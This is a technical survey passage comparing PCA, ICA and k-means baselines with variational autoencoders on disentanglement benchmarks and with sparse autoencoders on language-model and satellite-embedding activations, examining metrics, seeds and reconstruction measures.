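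Local PCA gives a separate set of axes at every point, and nothing connects the first axis at one image with the first axis at another. Even a VAE whose directions matched local PCA perfectly would add this connection, because it joins the first axes into one coordinate that runs along the curved data. Whether that coordinate keeps the same meaning along its length depends on the data and cannot be inferred from the decoder's orthogonality.

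## PCA and ICA against variational autoencoders on data with known factors

Researchers need data with known factors to test whether a VAE's latents match those factors better than principal components do. They generate such data with a program that renders each image from a list of settings, then score how well the latents correspond to those settings. PCA and ICA also produce a code for each image, so researchers can score them the same way.

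### The test images

The dSprites dataset from earlier sections is also called 2Dshapes. It contains images of a square, an oval and a heart at 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Every combination appears exactly once, so the factors are statistically independent.

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) made dSprites a benchmark for disentanglement. They spaced the factor settings finely, so that each step changes few pixels. When they spaced the settings more coarsely, the β-VAE's score fell. Having fewer images does not fully explain the fall, because the model still learned a disentangled code from 55% of the images when the fine spacing was kept.

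### The β-VAE metric

Higgins and colleagues score a code by how easily a simple classifier can tell which factor two images share:

1. Pick one factor at random, for example size.
2. Draw two images with the same size and random values of everything else.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between the two codes, latent by latent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $L$ pairs and average the differences. The result is one vector with an entry for each latent.
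5. Produce many such vectors, train a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from them, and report its accuracy on new vectors.

Suppose each of four latents stores one factor, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two random values of a latent then differ by 1/3 on average. If the two items in each pair have the same size, the average difference is 0 for the size latent and about 1/3 for the others. The classifier can identify the shared factor from the latent whose average difference is 0, so this code scores 100%. Random guessing would score 25%.

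A code can also score well without being disentangled. *β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that the classifier can reach 100% accuracy when one factor has no latent of its own. The classifier can identify that factor by elimination when none of the latents for the other factors has a small difference.

A code that mixes factors can also score high simply because the factors have different variances. Let factors $a$ and $b$ be uniformly distributed, with the range of $b$ 1.5 times that of $a$, and let the two latents mix them equally, as $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If the pairs share $b$, only $a$ varies, and both latents differ by a third less on average than if the pairs share $a$. From a single pair, the best classifier identifies the shared factor about 60% of the time. Averaging the differences over 64 pairs removes most of the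 randomness and raises the accuracy to about 99%.

Fil and colleagues varied $L$ from 16 to 256 on dSprites. Larger values raised scores, especially those of PCA and ICA, and narrowed the gaps between β-VAEs with different values of $\beta$. Higgins and colleagues did not say how to choose $L$, so two papers that use different values can report different margins over PCA for the same codes.

### The mutual information gap and DCI

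The mutual information gap (MIG) is stricter. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor $v_k$, the MIG compares the most informative latent, $z_{(1)}$, with the second most informative, $z_{(2)}$:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k)-I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Dividing by the entropy $H(v_k)$, the total uncertainty about the factor, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The mixed code above has a MIG of 0, because both latents are equally informative about $a$ and equally informative about $b$.

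DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Locatello and colleagues compute it by training decision trees to predict each factor from the latents and recording how much the trees rely on each latent. A latent has a disentanglement score of 1 if it helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall disentanglement score averages these, with more weight on the latents the trees use most. Completeness measures whether the trees rely on a single latent to predict each factor, and informativeness is the prediction error.

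The two metrics disagree when a factor needs two latents, as rotation does if the code stores its sine and cosine. The MIG is then low for rotation, but DCI disentanglement can be perfect because neither latent responds to anything else. Locatello and colleagues show two models whose traversals look about equally disentangled. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other has 0.33 and 0.94.

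*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) points out that common metrics can also match the same latent to two factors and can miss information that only a combination of latents carries. For example, colour may depend on whether two binary latents are equal, even though neither latent alone helps predict it. The paper proposes matching each factor to a different latent, then testing how well a classifier predicts the factor from that latent alone and from all the other latents.

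All of these metrics examine only the encoder, so none of them tests control.

### The 2017 comparison and its reproduction

Higgins and colleagues compared codes with ten latents to the first ten components from PCA and ICA. Fil and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021. The table gives mean scores on the β-VAE metric, in percent.

| Code | 2017, four factors | 2021, four factors | 2021, five factors |
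|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 45.8 | – | – |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1 | – | – |
| VAE ($\beta=1$) | 61.6 | 82.4 | 64.3 |
| β-VAE ($\beta=4$) | 99.2 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| β-VAE ($\beta=10$) | – | 86.9 | 76.8 |
| PCA | 84.9 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| ICA | 42.0 | 83.9 | 69.0 |

In the 2017 results, PCA beat the ordinary VAE by 23 points. It also beat InfoGAN (73.5%), a generative adversarial network designed to find factors without labels. Only the β-VAE and a network trained with some knowledge of the factors did better, both scoring about 99%.

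Two choices described in the 2017 appendix helped the β-VAE. First, the metric covered position (as two factors), size and rotation, but not shape. Fil and colleagues found that including shape lowered every method's score. Second, Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores, because some training runs had diverged. This rule favours unstable methods. In the reproduction, the four-factor scores for $\beta=4$ had a standard deviation of 16 points, compared with 4 for PCA. The median score for $\beta=4$ was 95%, so discarding the lower half would have raised the mean from 89% to at least 95%.

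The ICA baseline was also weak in 2017. Because of memory limits, Higgins and colleagues fitted ICA separately to each pair of shapes and averaged the three scores. Fil and colleagues used only 2,500 images but tuned the settings, which they call crucial, and ICA's score rose from 42% to 84%. The original gap between ICA and the β-VAE was therefore largely due to how Higgins and colleagues had fitted ICA.

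In Fil and colleagues' reproduction, PCA and the β-VAE with $\beta=4$ scored almost the same on four of the five factors. On all five, the β-VAE with $\beta=10$ scored 7 points higher than PCA on average, but they ran only four seeds (random starting points for training), and the β-VAE's standard deviation was 11 points.

The evidence for the VAE is stronger with a better network architecture. Using a convolutional encoder and decoder, which process images in small overlapping patches, Fil and colleagues often reached nearly 100% on four factors and around 90% on five, where PCA scored about 20 points lower. However, when they inspected traversals of models with almost perfect scores, they judged that generally only two of the five latents were learnt well. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore be due to a lenient metric.

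### Why PCA does well on dSprites

A second test from 2017 helps show what PCA captures. Higgins and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the exact value of each factor from each code. Accuracy is in percent.

| Factor | Guessing | PCA | ICA | VAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 33.3 | 43.4 | 59.6 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Size | 16.7 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 24.1 | 43.0 |
| Rotation | 2.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
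| Horizontal position | 3.1 | 60.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 52.3 |
| Vertical position | 3.1 | 60.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 | 49.5 |

PCA was better than the β-VAE at predicting position and worse at everything else. PCA averaged 41.3% and the β-VAE 43.0%. The ordinary VAE averaged 21.8%, barely above the 20.4% of a VAE with random weights. This test measures only what a linear classifier can extract from the whole code, so a model can score well even if no single latent matches a factor.

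PCA captures position well because of how the images are made. Each image shows a white shape on a black background, so its coordinate on any component is the sum of that component's weights over the pixels the shape covers, minus a constant. Moving the shape changes many pixels, so position accounts for much of the variance and the leading components must reflect it.

If a component's weights rise evenly from −1 at the left edge of the image to +1 at the right, a shape of 100 pixels centred where the weight is 0.4 adds 40 to the component's score. Moving the shape to the right steadily raises the score. Rotating it around its centre does not change the score, because the weights gained on one side cancel those lost on the other. Enlarging it to 200 pixels doubles the score to 80. The score therefore depends on horizontal position and size, but not on rotation. Real components are less regular,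 but broad patterns of this kind would explain why PCA predicted position so well and rotation hardly better than chance.

The β-VAE's advantage is clearest for rotation, which changes fine detail in ways that depend on the shape's position. A few fixed pixel patterns cannot represent such changes across the whole image. The ten principal components explained only 60.8% of the pixel variance.

### Harder images

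Fil and colleagues suspected that dSprites was too easy, so they also used two sets of colour images. One of these, 3Dshapes, has 480,000 images of an object in a coloured room, with six factors. The β-VAE still scored very highly on it, but the scores for PCA and ICA dropped sharply. Fil and colleagues suggest that flattening the three colour channels into one list of numbers may have caused the drop. This is unlikely for PCA, which ignores the arrangement of pixels. A more plausible reason is that colour and viewing angle interact. The angle determines which pixels belong to the wall, and the wall's colour determines the values of those pixels, so no single fixed pattern represents either factor.

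The baselines also had little data. Fil and colleagues fitted PCA to 3,500 colour images and ICA to 1,000, though each image consists of 12,288 numbers. The direction of the result is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain, especially for ICA.

The third set, MPI3D, shows a robot arm and has seven factors. Fil and colleagues used its 1,036,800 computer-rendered images. Averaged over the values of $\beta$, the VAEs scored about 35%, compared with more than 90% on 3Dshapes. The best value was $\beta=0.1$, followed by $\beta=1$, so increasing $\beta$, which is meant to encourage disentanglement, reduced it. Without the labels, somebody who had adopted $\beta=4$ from dSprites would not have known this.

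### Random seeds and the choice of model

Locatello and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by training more than 14,000 models. They trained six kinds of VAE at six regularisation strengths (such as six values of $\beta$) on eight datasets, with 50 seeds for each combination. All the models used the same architecture and ten latents.

The type of VAE explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Type and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A lucky seed was often enough for a run with a poor setting to outscore an unlucky run with a better one. PCA has no seed and always yields the same components from the same data, so comparing it with the best of 50 VAEs, or even with their average, can mislead someone who intends to train only one.

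Choosing a good run would solve the problem, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do it without labels. Neither reconstruction error nor the VAE's own loss consistently tracked disentanglement. They also tested whether a setting that worked well in one case would do at least as well as a randomly chosen one in another:

| Setting chosen using | Success rate with a new seed |
|---|---|
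| Same metric, same dataset | 81.9% |
| Different metric, same dataset | 62.1% |
| Same metric, different dataset | 59.6% |
| Different metric, different dataset | 52.7% |

The last row is close to chance. Most of the metrics ranked models fairly similarly on dSprites and most of its variants, but the metrics agreed only mildly on other datasets.

PCA's latents are uncorrelated by construction. In a β-VAE, raising $\beta$ made the noisy codes that the decoder receives during training less correlated, but made the encoder's means more correlated. Researchers normally use the means as the code, so a strongly regularised β-VAE can have more redundant latents than PCA.

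### Changing the images without changing the factors

The noise argument in the previous section links a VAE's latents to the directions of greatest local variance. Zietlow and colleagues used this idea to construct images that should mislead VAEs. They trained β-VAEs repeatedly on the same data and kept the most and least disentangled models, as measured by the MIG. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, determined by that image's factors. The pattern had to make images easier to reconstruct from the entangled model's latents and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled model's. It could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3Dshapes.

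As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum strength. The table gives the MIG of models trained on each version, averaged over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites original | dSprites altered | dSprites noise | 3Dshapes original | 3Dshapes altered | 3Dshapes noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
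| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize dependence between latents, and SlowVAE assumes that factors change only occasionally over time. PCL is a nonlinear method related to ICA that uses the order of images in a sequence and doesn't add noise as a VAE does. A plain autoencoder scored 0.09 on the original dSprites and 0.06 on the original 3Dshapes.

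The results for 3Dshapes are convincing. Noise left every VAE's score about the same or slightly higher, but the designed pattern cut all of the scores by more than half and brought the β-VAE's almost down to that of a plain autoencoder. The results for dSprites are less convincing, because noise alone lowered scores considerably and lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed pattern did.

PCL's scores hardly changed, so a method with a different bias could still recover the factors from the altered images. Zietlow and colleagues also tried other regularisation strengths. Much stronger regularisation restored some of the MIG, but mainly in models that had begun to switch off necessary latents. The original scores therefore depended on a match between the images and the VAE's bias.

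### Scoring other directions in the code

The MIG and similar metrics score individual latents, so they underrate a code that stores each factor cleanly along a direction that combines several latents. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, use PCA to search for such directions. They fix one factor, vary the rest, encode the resulting images and find the direction along which the codes vary least. They repeat this many times with different fixed values and take the direction that agrees best with all the results. They then project the codes onto the chosen direction for each factor and score the resulting coordinates as if they were latents.

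The largest change was in the AVAE, an autoencoder with a deterministic encoder that matches the overall distribution of its codes to the prior. Its MIG on 3Dshapes rose from 0.08 to 0.67. For β-TCVAE, whose diagonal noise favours alignment with the axes, the MIG rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. This difference fits the noise theory. It also means that a low MIG in an autoencoder without such noise is weak evidence that its code lacks the factors.

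The new scores still depend on labels, because finding the directions requires images that share a known factor. The fair linear baseline would run the same search within the first six principal components of the pixels, since Saha and colleagues gave every model six latents. The search can also fail when a model leaves a latent unused. That latent hardly varies whichever factor is fixed, so it may be selected every time. This might explain why β-TCVAE's MIG on dSprites fell from 0.20 to 0.18.

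### PCA inside an autoencoder

Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-VAE*, made PCA part of the autoencoder. A nonlinear encoder turns an image into features $h$, a PCA layer projects them onto $Q$ perpendicular directions, and a nonlinear decoder reconstructs the image:

$$\hat h = CC^\top(h-\mu)+\mu$$

The columns of $C$ are the directions and $\mu$ is a running mean. During training, Oja's rule moves the columns towards the principal components of the current features, one batch at a time. The model minimises only squared error, with no sampling noise or prior penalty, so despite its name it lacks the parts of a VAE that favour disentanglement.

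Lu and colleagues report that single components correspond to pose, lighting and gender cues in photographs of faces. They could not compute a MIG or DCI score for these components because their dataset, CelebA-HQ, came without labels. The loss also gives no strong reason to expect single components to match such factors, because the encoder can stretch a feature and the decoder can shrink it again, which changes the order of the components but not the reconstruction.

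The experiments measure reconstruction, and Lu and colleagues report better results than autoencoders that replace features with entries from a learned list. But their best configuration keeps 100% of the directions, so $CC^\top$ is the identity matrix and the PCA layer returns the features unchanged. The result therefore cannot show that restricting the code to principal components helps.

### Independent factors and real photographs

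Every benchmark above draws its factors independently, which suits ICA and the VAE's prior because both assume independence. If a method cannot beat PCA under these conditions, there is little reason to think it is better at finding factors. Even a method that does may lose its advantage when factors are correlated, as they usually are in real data.

Higgins and colleagues (2016) tested a VAE on images whose parts vary together. They drew an amoeba with four arms whose lengths changed in two linked pairs, so the VAE never saw some combinations, such as a long third arm with a short fourth. The VAE learned one latent for each pair rather than each arm, and a third latent that divided the range of one pair in two. This code would have scored high on a benchmark with the two pairs as its factors, but low on one with the four arms.

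Similar mixtures appear in photographs. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues presented several latents as factors discovered in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. One of these latents turns an elderly man into a younger woman. If the women in the collection tend to be younger than the men, a single latent for age and gender summarises the data efficiently. PCA would also tend to combine the two, because it favours directions along which many pixels change together.

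## PCA and clustering against sparse autoencoders without labels

No one knows the true factors behind a language model's activations, so researchers cannot score a code against them as they do on dSprites. Instead, they measure how well a written description predicts when a direction is active, how few directions it takes to change the model's output, or how accurately a code reconstructs the activations. SAEs have beaten PCA on all three measures, but the margin depends heavily on how the comparison restricts PCA.

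### Superposition

The main reason to expect SAEs to win is the superposition hypothesis. Cunningham and colleagues write an activation vector as

$$x = \sum_j a_j\, g_j$$

where each $g_j$ is the direction of one feature and the strengths $a_j$ are mostly zero. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ perpendicular directions. If a layer stores more features than that, as the hypothesis supposes, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up part of another. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once.

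Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, at 120° to one another:

$$g_1 = (1, 0), \qquad g_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad g_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Consider three features whose directions $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are unit vectors 120° apart in a plane. Each input contains exactly one feature at strength 1, and all three are equally common. The variance is then ½ in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes and one component explains 50% of the variance. If the first axis lies along $g_1$, its coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −½ for the other two. Anyone naming the negative side of this axis would find two unrelated features there.

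An SAE can use the three directions for both its encoder and its decoder. On an input that contains only the first feature, the encoder's scores are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative scores to zero removes the interference, and the one active latent reconstructs the input exactly. This works only because the features are sparse. If the first two features are both present, the scores are ½, ½ and −1, so the right latents are active but at half the correct strength.

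Two principal components also reconstruct all of these inputs perfectly, so PCA can reconstruct well despite superposition when it can use every component. Superposition does predict that single components will mix features and that PCA will need more nonzero coefficients per input than an SAE.

### Autointerpretation

To find out whether single directions mix features, Cunningham and colleagues used autointerpretation, a method that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier in 2023. One language model describes a latent and another tests the description:

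1. Record the latent's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show GPT-4 five of them, and ask it to describe when the latent is active.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
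4. Report the correlation between the predicted and actual activations as the latent's score.

Scores are typically far below 1. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, averaging about 0.31. One of them scored only 0.19, even though GPT-4's description of it as responding to legal terms and court cases sounds convincing.

The main comparison used Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 512-dimensional activation vectors. Cunningham and colleagues compared an SAE with 1,024 latents against PCA, ICA, random directions and the individual coordinates of the activation vector, which are the closest equivalent to neurons in this part of the model. They scored 150 directions for each method. The SAE's directions scored far higher in the early layers, but ICA was about as good by layer 4, and the SAE barely improved on the baselines in the final layer.

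The scoring method may explain part of the decline. Late layers prepare the model's next word, so a latent's effect on the output may describe it better than the text that activates it, and GPT-4 received only the text. SAEs may also work less well in late layers. Cunningham and colleagues mention both explanations but cannot distinguish between them using their scores.

They also considered two ways the scoring might favour the SAE. First, mixing strongly activating fragments with random ones makes prediction easier, because the strongly activating fragments mostly have large values and the random ones small values. With random fragments alone, every method scored lower, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. Second, a PCA coordinate is nonzero on almost every token, whereas an SAE latent is active only above a threshold, which leaves less activity to explain. As a control,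 they let PCA and ICA keep only their strongest few directions on each input. They report that this difference does not explain the SAE's advantage.

Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation vector has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, which fits poorly with the usual account of superposition. PCA could have supplied as many directions as these smaller dictionaries, so the SAE's higher scores do not come from having more directions than dimensions. Sparsity and the freedom to place directions at any angle to each other are more likely causes. ICA also allows any angle and finds coordinates that are far from normally distributed, as sparse ones are, which may be why it was the strongest baseline.

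### Changing an output with few directions

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the directions matter to the model. In a task called indirect object identification, a model reads a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a second version with another name in Bob's place and recorded the latents $\bar c_j$. Then they ran the original sentence and edited its activations at one layer:

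$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_j - c_j)\, d_j$$

Here $c_j$ are the latents on the original sentence, $d_j$ their decoder directions and $F$ the set of latents chosen for editing. If the edit carries over everything that matters, the model should make the same prediction as it does on the second sentence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two predictions. For each method, an automated search over 50 examples ranked the directions by usefulness.

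At layer 11, the SAE reached the same divergence as PCA with fewer edited directions and smaller edits. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. This control matters because searching over more candidate directions gives a better chance of finding a good one.

With enough edits, PCA does better than an SAE on this test, because editing all 1,024 principal components turns $x$ into exactly the activation from the second sentence and brings the divergence to zero. An SAE reconstructs imperfectly, so its divergence stays above zero, and sparser dictionaries level off at a higher divergence. The test therefore shows that SAEs concentrate the relevant information in fewer directions, at least for this task. It does not include ICA, which had come closest to SAEs on autointerpretation.

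### Massive activations and explained variance

Comparing reconstructions by explained variance requires neither a language model as judge nor a chosen task, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a few extreme values can dominate this measure. On certain tokens, often the first in a text, some coordinates of the activation vector become enormous. These massive activations are related to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. In the middle layers of ten language models, massive activations place between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component.

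The effect on the score follows from splitting the error. Let $w$ be the first component's share of the variance, and let FVU be the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus explained variance. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so only the last term matters. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component's share of the variance, $w$, is 0.9989. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explain 99.96% of this model's variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

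The same effect hides the difference between an SAE and PCA. The first component and the next 64 together explain about 99.93% of the variance in Qwen, which looks almost as good as the SAE. Of the variance outside the first component, those 64 explain only 41%, while the SAE explains 68%.

Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. A TopK SAE can represent the first component with a single latent along it, or with two latents at 60° to it on opposite sides. If the component has the value 10, each of the two contributes 5 along the component and 8.7 perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel. Both solutions have zero error, so training does not favor either. Removing only one of the pair leaves an error of 5 along the component and 8.7 perpendicular to it, which can make that latent look very important to the model.

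In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in an SAE trained from a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. PCA finds the same first component every time. To fix the instability, they removed that component before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. Combining the two in this way raised the share of top latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. It also reduced the error outside the first component in every model tested, by 34% in Qwen.

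Other precautions may be enough in some models. Leaving out the first token lowers the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share is still 99.7% in Qwen. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every token's activations before encoding them, which almost closes the gap between the two error measures.

### Matching the budgets

Even with the right measure, it is unclear how many components PCA should get. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark suite for SAEs, includes a PCA baseline that uses every component. This baseline reconstructs perfectly, but its L0 is close to the number of dimensions, which may be several thousand. An SAE with 64 active latents cannot be ranked against it on reconstruction alone, because the SAE has more error but a much sparser code.

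Keeping only the first 64 PCA components matches the number of latents an SAE uses per token, but PCA is still at a disadvantage because the SAE can use a different 64 on every token. Delisle and Tan therefore tested two versions. Fixed PCA always keeps the same components, while adaptive PCA keeps the largest coefficients on each token. Because the components are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, so keeping the largest minimises it. If a token has the coefficients 5, 1, 0 and 4 and the budget is two, fixed PCA keeps the 5 and the 1, for an error of 16, while adaptive PCA keeps the 5 and the 4, for an error of 1.

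The table gives the FVU outside the first component, where both versions of PCA use 64 coefficients. The SAE has 64 active latents in total. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE that adaptive PCA closes.

| Model | Dimensions | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 57% |
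| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 45% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 44% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 24% |

The SAE has the lowest reconstruction error in every model, which is the best evidence that its learned directions improve reconstruction. Delisle and Tan measured these errors on activations from the training set, which could favour the method with more parameters. Overfitting is not a serious worry, though, because the SAE's error for Gemma-2-2B was almost the same on new text (0.208) as on the training set (0.207).

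Choosing directions token by token accounts by itself for about half of the SAE's lead over fixed PCA in small models and about a quarter in larger ones. Qwen looks like an exception because its SAE wastes many latents on the first component. When the SAE is trained without that component, adaptive PCA closes 32% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE.

Adaptive PCA is not the strongest possible baseline, because PCA picks its axes to work best with a fixed set of components. Perpendicular axes chosen for sparse use would leave a smaller error. The SAE can also convey slightly more information through its choice of latents. For Gemma-2-2B, choosing 64 of 9,216 latents can carry about 550 bits. Choosing 64 of 2,303 components can carry about 420 bits, and the signs of their coefficients add another 64, which the SAE lacks because its latents are never negative. This difference is much smaller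 than the one between an SAE and fixed PCA, whose choice of components carries no information.

In Gemma-2-2B, 64 of the 2,303 remaining fixed PCA components explain 48% of the variance. If the activations were a superposition of many equally common features pointing in random directions, the variance would be spread almost evenly, and 64 components would explain about 3%. This does not refute superposition, because features that differ in frequency or tend to occur together could also concentrate the variance, but it means that a few fixed directions capture a substantial part of these activations.

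Delisle and Tan cite SAEBench's finding that a better trade-off between sparsity and error does not reliably improve an SAE's results on concept detection, disentanglement or autointerpretation.

### Satellite embeddings

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison on embeddings of satellite imagery. Their inputs are the vectors that two models, AlphaEarth (64 dimensions) and Tessera (128 dimensions), compute for each 10-metre pixel. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, with an average of 16 active per pixel.

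On AlphaEarth, 16 fixed principal components explained 70% of the variance, and the best SAE explained 97%. Choosing the 16 components separately for each pixel (adaptive PCA) raised PCA's share to 88%, which closed 67% of the gap with the SAE. On Tessera, fixed PCA explained 52%, adaptive PCA 72% and the SAE 92%, so adaptive PCA closed 50% of the gap.

Together with the language model results, these results suggest that adaptive PCA comes closer to matching an SAE when the number of coefficients is large relative to the number of dimensions. Sixteen coefficients are a quarter of AlphaEarth's dimensions and an eighth of Tessera's. The 64 coefficients used for the language models range from an eighth of the dimensions in Pythia-70M, where adaptive PCA closed 57% of the gap, to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, where it closed 24%. Comparing SAEs with PCA only on narrow vectors therefore tends to understate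 what a learned dictionary adds on wide ones.

ICA explained exactly as much as fixed PCA, because its whitening step keeps the same 16 principal components and the rotation that follows does not change the reconstruction. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each input from non-negative amounts of non-negative parts, explained slightly less.

Benson and colleagues also compared directions with reference maps of land cover, soil and terrain, grouped into 20 concepts. They counted a direction as aligned with a concept if its value separated that concept's pixels from others with an AUROC of at least 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a random pixel of the concept has a higher value than a random other pixel. Directions with consistently lower values for the concept also counted. The median principal component was aligned with nine concepts, while 88% of the SAE's latents were aligned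 with at most one, which appears to strongly favor the SAE.

Most of those latents were aligned with nothing at all, however, and the measure makes that hard to avoid. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction $a$ of a concept's pixels and on no others. It ranks the active pixels correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUROC is

$$a + \tfrac12(1-a) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{2}$$

A latent must be active on at least 30% of a concept's pixels to reach an AUROC of 0.65, but the average latent is active on only 1.6% of all pixels. Sparse latents therefore get low counts whatever they represent, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder did equally well. When Benson and colleagues picked the most specific direction for each concept, the SAE's latents detected it less well than coordinates of the original vector did, with average AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.84.

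The SAE's six strongest latents, which carried 40% of the total squared activation, were also related to the principal components. For five of the first six components, the closest of all 1,024 decoder directions belonged to one of these latents, with an absolute cosine between 0.51 and 0.79. The closest of 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions would typically reach about 0.4, so the lower value is weak evidence by itself. But by chance, these six latents would rarely include the closest match for five of the six components. Benson and colleagues conclude that the SAE splits the leading components into pieces, each covering one region of the world. This may make a latent easier to name, but PCA had largely found the underlying direction.

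### K-means

K-means is a more extreme test of sparsity because it describes each input with a single cluster. In an informal experiment, a researcher clustered activations from two middle layers of Pythia-70M into about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, to match the number of latents in publicly available SAEs. The clusters explained between 72% and 87% of the variance, which was comparable to ordinary SAEs with many active latents, though better SAEs often exceeded 90%.

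The researcher first reported figures of up to 90%, then lowered them after readers questioned the calculation. The main error was using different definitions of explained variance for the clusters and the SAEs. One reader who repeated the experiment got only 60%. Another tried GPT-2 with 3,072 clusters and found 87%, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

High k-means scores could mean that activations fall into separate clumps and that SAEs succeed by exploiting these clumps rather than by finding features that combine. To check this, the researcher also clustered random Gaussian data and got 70% to 85%, but warned that the code for this control had not been checked.

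A bound from information theory helps to judge that number. Choosing one of 16,384 clusters conveys 14 bits. For normal data spread evenly over 512 dimensions, no code of 14 bits can explain more than

$$1 - 2^{-2\cdot 14/512} \approx 3.7\%$$

of the variance in new data. A score of 70% or more on such data would point to a mistake. If the random data had the same covariance as the activations, on the other hand, the score is believable, because of massive activations. Delisle and Tan found 82% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-70M along the first component. Sixteen clusters spaced along a normally distributed component capture about 99% of its variance, which would already explain 81% of the total.

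The original result may have the same cause. If so, a single principal component would explain about as much variance as thousands of clusters, and the k-means result would be weak evidence about whether activations are clumped. This explanation requires that the first component also dominated the clustered activations. For GPT-2 it probably did not. Delisle and Tan found 97% of GPT-2's variance in the first component, so 3,072 clusters should have explained at least that much, but they explained less. The reader may have used another layer or left out the first token. Clustering the activations after removing the first component would settle the question.

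K-means should also fall behind as inputs combine more features, because it needs a separate cluster for every combination. One reader suspected that small models mostly have simple features tied to single tokens, which suit clustering, and that larger models would be harder to cluster.

### Judging a reconstruction by the network's output

Instead of using explained variance, researchers can put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of 0.47 nats per token. Delisle and Tan measured an increase of 0.18 nats for a newer SAE in layer 3 of the same model. The layers and texts differ, so the improvement is only approximate, but both figures show a worsening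 that a high explained variance can hide.

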